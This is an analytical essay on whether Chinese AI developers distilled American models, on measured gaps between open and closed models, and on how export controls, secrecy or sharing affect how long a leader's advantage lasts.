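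The student learns only the skills that the developer's tasks bring out. It does not get the teacher's weights or the leader's training method, and it may do badly on tasks the developer left out. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than their teachers.

A student model could become better than its teacher at some tasks. By throwing out the teacher's mistakes, a developer can train the student on better answers than the teacher usually gives. The developer can then use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. But this further training takes compute, and so does running the finished model for millions of users.

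### The American accusations

Since January 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek, American firms have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of extracting 16 million exchanges from Claude.

The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, The Telegraph India reported. He named no companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he thought the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities but were similar enough to sell at a lower price.

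In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claim that six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

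The agencies claim that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train its own V3 and R1. But several of those models came out after the first V3, released in December 2024, and the first R1, released in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1.

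The original V3 and R1 therefore cannot have learned from most of the models on the list. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times up to December, so the agencies probably mean these later versions, though they do not specify any. Even so, three of the American models came out after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly distilled them. If the rest of the list is correct, it is evidence that DeepSeek used American models to improve its later work, but only weak evidence that distillation produced the first R1, whose low cost caused the original alarm in Washington.

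Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 by distillation. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many places, so this does not establish that R1 was distilled from an American model.

Some of the conduct the agencies describe is also ordinary. Moonshot's listed teacher models include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to download and modify. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* explains that distilling open-weight models is widely accepted. The agencies add that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. This may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it is not distillation.

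The charges against Moonshot and Z.AI concern much newer models. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning. If these charges are true, Chinese firms were learning from some of the best American models available. Reuters reported that Moonshot denies building Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations.

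### Is distillation the core of China's progress?

The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that Chinese firms find distillation valuable, but to show that it is central, one would need to know how much of a model's later training came from American models' answers and how good the model would be without them. Just Security made the same distinction before the agencies published their charges, and found that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

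The volume of data does not show how much copying helps a follower either. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint contained 500 tokens, they would total 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 10 trillion that a large model might learn from. But most of those trillions are ordinary text from the first stage of training. Later stages use far less data, and a small collection of good answers can make a considerable difference there, as the Shanghai researchers hoped when they trained Qwen on 10,750 examples.

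People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations thought it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Hindustan Times, Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese firms earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI complains that its models are being distilled and would gain from stricter protection.

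China's government rejects the charges. Its commerce ministry says distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The general point is correct. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The ministry also claims that American firms have extensively distilled Chinese models (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*).

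But some uses of a standard technique can still break a supplier's rules. Chinese developers seem to recognise this. One person told Reuters that the developers had asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

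Chinese documents provide evidence independent of American accusations. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a report in November 2026 and found that distillation had spread from universities to industry. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents could work together on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

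The government documents encourage distillation, mainly to put small, cheap models into factories. They do not tell companies to distil American models. A Chinese firm that distils its own large model into one small enough to run on a factory computer gains nothing from the United States.

A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found a similar mixture in the armed forces. Researchers in one military unit used an American model, GPT-3.5, as the teacher. They had it summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. In other cases, military researchers used distillation to make an image-processing model small enough for a drone, or a target-recognition model small enough for equipment in the field. Reuters names no American teacher for either. Researchers at China's Army Engineering University treated distillation as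 a threat and proposed ways to hide the information that a model's answers reveal.

Together, these documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers regularly learn from American models. But many of the teacher models in them, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are well behind the frontier, and the student models are often small and built for narrow tasks. The documents contain much less evidence about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained their best models. Distillation has probably saved Chinese laboratories considerable time and compute, but how much of their progress it accounts for is unknown. This matters to American policy because stopping distillation would widen the gap a great deal if the officials are right, but only a little if Ball is right.

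### What copying cannot provide

A follower can distil only a model that it can query, so a leader that uses its best model only in its own research gives followers no chance to distil it. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that Anthropic reported further distillation by seven Chinese laboratories after its February complaint, all of it aimed at generally available models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the breakthroughs.

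Copying has also become harder in some fields, even for a follower with good spies. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, winter 2018/19), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute the common belief that rising powers can cheaply close a military gap by using the leader's research. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite global trade, better communications and cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex, with so many interacting parts, that a follower now needs much of the leader's experience to make them work.

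Very small faults can ruin a modern weapon. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A stolen blueprint shows the shape of a turbine blade, but it does not give a factory the skill to make thousands of blades that never crack.

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to some software too. They write in War on the Rocks that even 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, or 5,900 per million, cause serious trouble in a modern fighter, which runs on millions of lines. Engineers have to find and fix these defects while the software controls a real aircraft, and the experience they gain is hard to steal.

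AI models are easier to copy than fighter aircraft for two reasons. A copied file of weights behaves exactly like the original on suitable chips, whereas a factory working from a stolen blueprint still has to learn how to build the aircraft. An imperfect copy of a model can also be very useful. A chatbot that gives a slightly worse answer once in a thousand times will lose almost no customers, but an engine that fails that often will kill pilots. Schneider and Mittelsteadt similarly found that Chinese firms had struggled to turn blueprints into commercial jets, but competed well in chip design and social media, where they could build directly on foreign software.

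The argument applies better to the technology around a model than to the model itself. The lithography machines that make advanced chips are at least as hard to imitate as a jet engine, which limits the compute a follower has for training and running what it copies. The argument also applies to AI inside weapons. A state that copied a rival's best language model would still have to connect it to its own sensors, missiles and command systems, and make sure it almost never failed in battle.

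## How long a lead lasts when the follower can copy

A follower that copies well can stay close behind the leader for years without drawing level. The gap can be measured as the *raw lead*, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, or as the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now. A government considering a slowdown needs to know the catch-up time, but test results show only the raw lead. Neither the United States nor China has ever stopped, so the catch-up time can only be estimated from assumptions about how the follower makes progress.

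### What the measurements show

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model available was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. For each day, it measured the time since the best model overall had last not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. For January 2023 to October 2025, it had found an average gap of three months.

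These averages depend on what counts as "clearly better". Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model did better in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open-weight model needed a higher actual score to count as level, the average gap in 2026 would be six months instead of four.

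Six months is probably the better figure. The average gap was also 8 points on the index, which would take the leaders about seven months to gain at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best score since September 2024. Even seven months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones.

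The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a narrower skill, attacking computer systems. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then had each model attack a simulated company network on its own. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months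 older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at cyber tasks. The Chinese models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI has fewer long tests and treats their results as weaker evidence.

Later results do not show the gap still shrinking. On a different set of tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In July, AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

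A model that is months behind can still be very useful and may be much cheaper. In AISI's network test, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

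### Why these are not gaps between China and the United States

These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, not China's distance from the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The gap would disappear without any progress in China if an American firm published the weights of its best model. If Chinese firms stopped publishing weights, the gap would grow even if their models kept improving.

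Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, more than twice the gap between open and closed models over almost the same period. One likely reason is that the American company Meta published some of the best open-weight models early in that period. AISI tested only two Chinese models against American ones, and only on cyber tasks, and it cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

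All these figures also leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a public gap of four months is really a gap of seven, unless the follower has hidden models too. Release dates can also make a follower look further behind than it is. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 before it published the weights.

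### How cheaper training shortens a lead

A follower with less compute than the leader can reach the same capability by waiting for training methods to become more efficient. Suppose the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position, and its compute does not grow. The follower has to wait 21 months if the compute needed falls to a third each year, or 10 months if it falls to a tenth.

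Researchers disagree about how fast methods really improve, partly because laboratories enlarge their training runs at the same time. Two figures from research on self-improving AI give a rough upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a 15 per cent gain in efficiency adds about one point to the Epoch index. If efficiency alone explained the index's rise of 14 points a year, methods would have to improve sevenfold every year, and the follower would wait 12 months. Part of the rise came from larger training runs, so methods have probably improved more slowly and the wait would be longer.

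The measured lag of seven months is shorter than this calculation predicts. The difference could come from distillation, methods that Chinese laboratories invented, growth in Chinese compute, or Chinese firms concentrating compute on fewer models. The measurements cannot separate these explanations. The distinction matters for the catch-up time because only some of them depend on the leader continuing to advance.

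### Why a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its raw lead

Gan (2026) derives a catch-up time from the raw lead in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by a single economist. The paper's numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of what the United States or China can do, but its central argument is short enough to check by hand.

Gan supposes that a follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month. Copying adds a fixed share *d* of the gap *G* between the leader's capability and its own. The follower's monthly progress is therefore

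*a* + *dG*.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at this speed. As it shrinks, the follower has less left to copy and slows down.

To find when the gap reaches zero, add the constant *a*/*d* to it. The speed *a* + *dG* equals *d* × (*G* + *a*/*d*), so the sum *G* + *a*/*d* always shrinks at the rate *d*, as a radioactive substance does. When the follower draws level, *G* is zero and only *a*/*d* remains. By then the sum has become 1 + *u* times smaller, where *u* = *dG*/*a* and *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stopped. Something that shrinks at the rate *d* needs ln(1 + *u*)/*d* months to become 1 + *u* times smaller, so the catch-up time is

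*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*.

The number *u* is the ratio of what the follower gains from copying to what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from copying.

If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed, *G*/(*a* + *dG*). This is how long the follower would take to draw level if it kept up its current speed. It cannot do so once the leader has stopped, because much of that speed comes from copying. The catch-up time is therefore longer than the raw lead by a factor of

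(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

Without copying, the factor is 1 and the two times are equal. The factor grows as the follower relies more on copying.

### An example with a six-month lead

If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the factor is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Copying then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress. The value of *d* is about 0.13, so copying closes the gap at a rate of about 13 per cent a month.

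The table shows the gap between the leader and the follower after the leader stops. One unit is the capability the follower gained each month before the leader stopped, so the gap starts at 6 units.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
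| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

After six months, the follower still has almost a third of the way to go and is moving at less than half its original speed, although going by the raw lead, it would have caught up by then. Over the whole year, copying supplies 3.6 of the 6 units and the follower's own research supplies 2.4.

Gan calculated the 80 per cent from estimates of the raw lead and the catch-up time, not from measurements of how much Chinese laboratories copy. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The longer time reflects its view that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans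 discovered. The AI Futures Project had therefore assumed that copying was important, and Gan's formula converts that assumption into a percentage.

The percentage is also very sensitive to the inputs. With the same 12-month catch-up time, copying would supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the raw lead were 4 months, and 58 per cent if it were 8 months. The formula is more useful for calculating how long catching up would take under different views of how much China copies. If the raw lead is 6 months, China would catch up in less than 7 months if copying supplies only 20 per cent of its progress, and in 12 months if copying supplies 80 per cent. American officials who consider distillation the main source of China's progress should therefore expect a pause to be less dangerous than people who credit Chinese research would.

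### When the follower overtakes

A leader may slow down without stopping, gaining *v* units a month. The gap then grows by *v* and shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month. If *v* is at least as large as *a*, the follower never passes the leader, because copying adds less as the gap narrows and the follower's own research is no faster than the leader's. The gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where both progress at the same rate. If *v* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader first reaches a goal that ends the race.

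In the example, a leader that slows to half its earlier speed stays ahead, because it still gains more than the 0.2 units a month that the follower gains from its own research. But the gap shrinks from 6 units towards 2.2, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under 7, so the leader would have much less time to react if the follower suddenly improved. If the leader slows to a tenth of its earlier speed, the follower passes it after about 16 months.

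A follower needs research of its own to overtake the leader. Copying alone cannot put it in front, however good it is at distillation or reading other laboratories' papers, because once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy. If *a* is zero, the gap in the example halves about every five months but never reaches zero.

The same equation implies that a leader gains little time by going faster. At a steady speed, its lead in months is (1 − *a*/*v*)/*d*. In the example, this is 6 months at the leader's original speed and only 6.8 at twice that speed, and it can never be more than 1/*d*, or about 7.5 months. The faster leader gets much further ahead in capability, but this gives the follower more to copy. The leader could lengthen its lead beyond that limit only by making copying slower, which is one purpose of restricting its technology.

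### A faster follower

Gan builds a fuller version of the model, in which compute doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research on both sides. In this version, copying closes 10.6 per cent of the gap a month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Gan chose the other numbers so that the follower would again catch up in 12 months.

In this version, the leader normally spends half its compute on research to improve its models, but it could cut this to 0.86 per cent of its total compute without being overtaken. This is partly because the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same date and capability. Gan also assumes that a laboratory needs four times the research compute to double its speed, so the leader can keep 13 per cent of its speed with 1.7 per cent of its usual research compute.

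This follower is too weak to represent China well. Gan calculates that the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute, whereas China has about 14 per cent of the American total. Under Gan's rule, research with that much compute would run about 38 per cent as fast as the leader's. Gan also calculates that a follower starting six months behind would catch up in 9.1 months if its own research ran at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months if it ran at 42 per cent. A follower with China's compute would therefore need about eight months, assuming it used its compute as well as the leader does.

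### Where the model is most likely to fail

The constant copying rate is the most doubtful assumption. The follower probably copies the easiest things first, such as published methods and skills that show up in a model's answers. The know-how that remains may be much harder to get, as Gilli and Gilli found with fighter aircraft. Suppose the follower in the example copies at the usual rate until 2 units of the gap remain, and then has to rely on its own research. It reaches that point in less than 6 months but needs almost 10 more to catch up, so the total time rises from 12 months to more than 15.

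Gan applies the copying rate to the whole gap, but copying also depends on what the leader lets others see. A leader that stopped development and kept its best models private would be safer than the formula implies. If it instead kept selling those models, as a firm that still needed revenue might, the follower would have more time to collect answers from the same models, and the copying rate might rise.

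The follower's own research may also change. Gan assumes the follower's research programme is fixed in advance, but a government that saw its rival stop might spend much more to try to get ahead. The follower's research might also depend on copied models more than the equation allows. Chinese engineers who use an American model to write their software make progress that looks like their own, but they would lose part of it if American models stopped improving.

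Gan's model also measures capability with a single number and assumes that the follower can copy the leader but not the reverse. AISI's results suggest that a follower can be four months behind on short cyber tasks and seven months behind on long ones, so it might catch up in one field long before another. American laboratories can also read the methods that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms publish, so a leader that was overtaken could become a fast follower itself, which would make its loss of the lead less permanent than in Gan's model.

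Theft could upset the calculation most, because the equation assumes that the follower copies a fixed share of the gap each month, while a spy could take everything at once. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state, so China could obtain an American model with superhuman abilities soon after its developers finished it. If spies stole the weights, the catch-up time for that model would fall from a year to the time China needed to load them onto enough chips.

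## Why a leader restricts its technology, and when that pays

A leader whose rivals copy its work can move faster, keep secrets, restrict trade or share the technology on its own terms. Moving faster achieves little by itself if copying stays easy, because it also gives the follower more to copy.

A leader can keep its technology secret by guarding weights and code, publishing less and limiting who can use its best models. This mainly slows copying. Trade restrictions, such as export controls on chips, mainly slow the follower's own research, though they also slow copying if the follower needs chips for it. A leader that shares its technology, by selling, licensing or publishing it, gives up part of its advantage in return for income, influence or a rival's decision not to compete.

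A leader cannot pursue all four fully at once. A firm that keeps its best model secret cannot earn money by selling it, and a ban on chip exports deprives chipmakers of revenue they might have spent on research.

### Krugman's reason to slow the spread

*A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) showed why a leading country can gain when its technology spreads slowly. In the model, the leader invents new goods, and at first only its workers can make them. Once a follower country learns to make a good, production moves there because wages are lower. The leader's workers earn more than the follower's only because they make goods that the follower cannot yet make.

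Suppose the number of goods in the world grows at a rate *v*, and each year the follower learns to make a share *t* of the goods that were exclusive to the leader. The average good then stays exclusive for 1/*t* years. In the long run, the ratio of exclusive goods to copied ones settles at *v*/*t*. Lecture slides from the University of Verona, *The Krugman model with product innovation*, derive the leader's wage relative to the follower's, which works out as

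*w*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>B</sub> = [(*v*/*t*) × (*L*<sub>B</sub>/*L*<sub>A</sub>)]<sup>1 − *θ*</sup>.

Here A is the leader, B is the follower and *L* is the number of workers in each. The number *θ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when buyers readily accept one good in place of another. The formula holds as long as the leader's wage is higher than the follower's.

Halving the transfer rate *t* multiplies the leader's relative wage by 2<sup>1 − *θ*</sup>. The increase is about 41 per cent if *θ* is 0.5 but only 7 per cent if *θ* is 0.9, because at the higher value customers who can no longer get a cheap version of the newest product are happy with an older one.

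The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two countries with equal workforces, a *θ* of 0.5 and 10 per cent more goods each year. Purchasing power is what a worker's wage can buy, with the leader's starting level set at 100.

| Share of exclusive goods copied each year | Leader's wage relative to follower's | Leader's purchasing power | Follower's purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times | 100 | 71 |
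| 2.5% | 2.0 times | 105 | 53 |
| 1.25% | 2.8 times | 106 | 37 |
| 0.625% | 4.0 times | 103 | 26 |

The first halving makes the leader's workers about 5 per cent richer and the follower's about 25 per cent poorer. The second adds almost nothing for the leader, and the third makes it poorer because its workers must then make goods that the follower could have made more cheaply. A government that wants its own people to be better off should therefore stop well short of a complete ban, though one that cares about its power relative to a rival might keep going, since the ratio of the leader's wages to the follower's rises with every halving.

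Krugman treated both rates as fixed. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, let firms decide how much to spend on inventing and copying, and warned that Krugman's results "may in fact be misleading". In his formula, for example, a larger workforce in the leading country lowers its relative wage, but Grossman and Helpman find that it raises it once firms can respond. Restriction can likewise change how much the leader invents. If it cuts both copying and the leader's innovation by 20 per cent, *v*/*t* stays the same and the leader's relative wage does not rise.

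### How many months restriction adds

Gan calculates how restriction would change the catch-up time. A small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds the same percentage of the raw lead. A small percentage cut in copying adds the same percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, that difference is also 6 months, so a 10 per cent cut in either research or copying adds about 0.6 months.

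The two policies have different effects when copying supplies more or less than half of the follower's progress. If the raw lead is 4 months and the catch-up time is still 12, a 10 per cent cut in copying adds 0.8 months and the same cut in own research adds 0.4. With a raw lead of 8 months, the cut in copying adds 0.4 months and the cut in own research adds 0.8. American officials who attribute most of China's progress to distillation should therefore put more effort into stopping it than into controlling chips, if both are equally hard.

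These gains assume that the restriction starts when the leader stops. If the restriction has already been in force for a few years while the leader was still advancing, the gap will also have grown. The same equation then gives a gain of about 1.3 months from the cut in copying and 0.8 months from the cut in the rival's own research.

In Gan's fuller model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which it copies, which represents better security for algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Gan models restrictions on hardware as two cuts to the follower's own research. Cutting its speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of research capacity adds 1.3. Slower growth has a modest effect because the follower still starts with the same capacity.

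These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan leaves out what the restrictions would cost and whether they are feasible. Halving all copying would be very hard, since copying includes reading published papers, and it would gain the leader less than three months. That gain matters little if progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal to a leader whose AI was rapidly speeding up its own research.

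### What restriction costs the leader

Suppose a chipmaker earns $100 billion a year, spends a fifth of it on research and makes a fifth of its sales in the restricted country. If it loses those sales and keeps spending the same share on research, its research budget falls from $20 billion to $16 billion. The loss is much smaller if other customers are waiting to buy the same chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a ban costs American chipmakers less now than it would if supply met demand.

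Customers cut off by restrictions also look for other suppliers. Winter-Levy (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reports the argument that American controls on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow and reduced the American share of the market. A ban can give the follower's own producers customers they could not have won in open competition, along with the money and experience to improve.

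A restriction can therefore help the leader at first and hurt it later. In the constant-speed example, a chip ban that cuts the follower's own research by 10 per cent raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 12.6. If the follower's new chip industry later makes its research 10 per cent faster than it would have been without the ban, the catch-up time drops to about 11.4 months. Such a ban benefits the leader if it can use the extra time to gain a lasting advantage before the follower's substitute chips arrive.

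The follower may also retaliate by withholding minerals, parts or access to its market. This does the most harm when the leader has no other supplier. Countries outside the rivalry can hurt the leader too. India and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, have tentatively taken part in American-backed work on AI safety, and might stop if the United States cut off their access to chips and models.

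### Anthropic's case for controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that tighter controls are worth these drawbacks. Its main argument is that an advantage in compute compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods, and those methods get more out of every chip. As AI takes over more of the research, the advantage should grow. A follower short of chips cannot make up for the shortage with better methods, because it needs chips to discover those methods.

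Anthropic also argues that China would have tried to replace American chips even without the controls, because it launched its largest programmes for a domestic chip industry years before them. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output will provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimates that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

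The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Controls would weaken its cheaper Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, and a law against distillation would protect its product. The paper does not discuss this interest. The argument could still be right, and outsiders can check the dates of the Chinese programmes and the forecasts of chip output. The dates show that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but the controls may still have changed its effort.

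Anthropic also notes that executives at Chinese laboratories blame the controls for their shortage of compute, while Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile. It suspects the officials of trying to influence American policy. The executives also have an interest in blaming the controls, because they want to buy American chips.

The 12-to-24-month target looks ambitious under Gan's simple equation. If the lead starts at six months, chip controls that stopped all of the follower's own research would raise it to only about 7.5 months, because the follower would keep copying. A 12-month lead would require copying to fall by half, and a 24-month lead by three quarters. Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, and notes that distilling a model takes considerable compute, so chip controls would slow some copying too. They would do much less to stop Chinese researchers from reading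 American papers. The equation may understate the value of controls, because it leaves out AI's ability to speed up AI research, on which Anthropic's argument depends.

### Selling widely instead

Winter-Levy describes three strategies for American AI exports, which he calls control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. They worry that a friendly but less reliable government could steal models from a data centre on its soil or, if a breakthrough seemed near, seize the centre as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also fear that having more countries at the frontier would make everyone rush AI development.

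Supporters of diffusion want American firms to sell as widely as they can before Chinese firms do. They expect buyers to stay with their first supplier, especially in cloud computing and business software. If changing suppliers would cost a country $5 billion in new equipment, software and training, a rival's offer must be at least $5 billion better or cheaper. A leader that sells early could then keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42 rests partly on this reasoning.

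Speed matters more on this view because running a model may take fewer advanced chips than training one. China could therefore offer local data centres to countries that the United States turns away, even while its laboratories lack the chips to match American training runs. Supporters also argue that AI carries political values, and that wide use of American systems would spread American ideas about privacy and free speech.

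The strategy of leverage lies between the other two. The United States would sell to countries such as Saudi Arabia in return for concessions, which might include security standards or limits on their dealings with China. For this to work, the buyer must believe that the United States will cut off supply if the buyer breaks the terms, but not for any other reason. If the buyer fears being cut off even when it keeps to the terms, it will pay extra for a supplier it trusts more.

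Beliefs about timing explain much of the disagreement. People who expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years tend to favour control, because even a short delay for a rival could be decisive. Those who expect AI to change the economy over decades care more about market share.

The United States combines the strategies. It restricts what China can buy and, under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, promotes exports of the "American AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications, to friendly countries. Anthropic supports both policies. They are compatible unless China gains access to the exported technology, for example because a Chinese laboratory can rent the chips from a data centre abroad.

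Some people would extend the diffusion strategy to China because they think Chinese firms with access to American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who wants American chips and dismisses the idea that buying them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling to China would bring the United States revenue but do little to keep China dependent on American chips. His company would benefit from the sales, though, so his assurance is weak evidence.

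### Sharing to keep a rival out of the race

A leader can also share enough of its technology that a weaker country sees no point in developing its own. Suppose running a programme costs that country *F* and gives it a chance *p* of being first. First place is worth *A*. If it comes second or stays out, it gets *B*, the value of using the leader's technology. Entering the race yields *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* − *F*, and staying out yields *B*, so the country enters only if

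*p* × (*A* − *B*) > *F*.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B*, 0.4 for *p* and 30 for *F*, the left side is 0.4 × 80 = 32, which is more than 30, so the country enters. If the leader shares enough to raise *B* to 35, the left side falls to 0.4 × 65 = 26 and the country stays out.

Sharing can benefit the leader too. Suppose first place is also worth 100 to the leader, second place is worth 20, and sharing reduces its payoff by 15. If it shares nothing, the other country enters, and the leader has a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of 20, or 68 on average. If it shares, it is certain of first place and gets 85.

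The plan fails if sharing makes the other country a much better competitor. If *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the left side becomes 0.5 × 65 = 32.5 and the country enters after all, with a better chance of winning than before. The leader would therefore want to share the benefits of its technology, such as medicines or the use of a model, but not the means to build the next model. AI makes this difficult because a model's answers are useful both to customers and to developers who want to distil the model.

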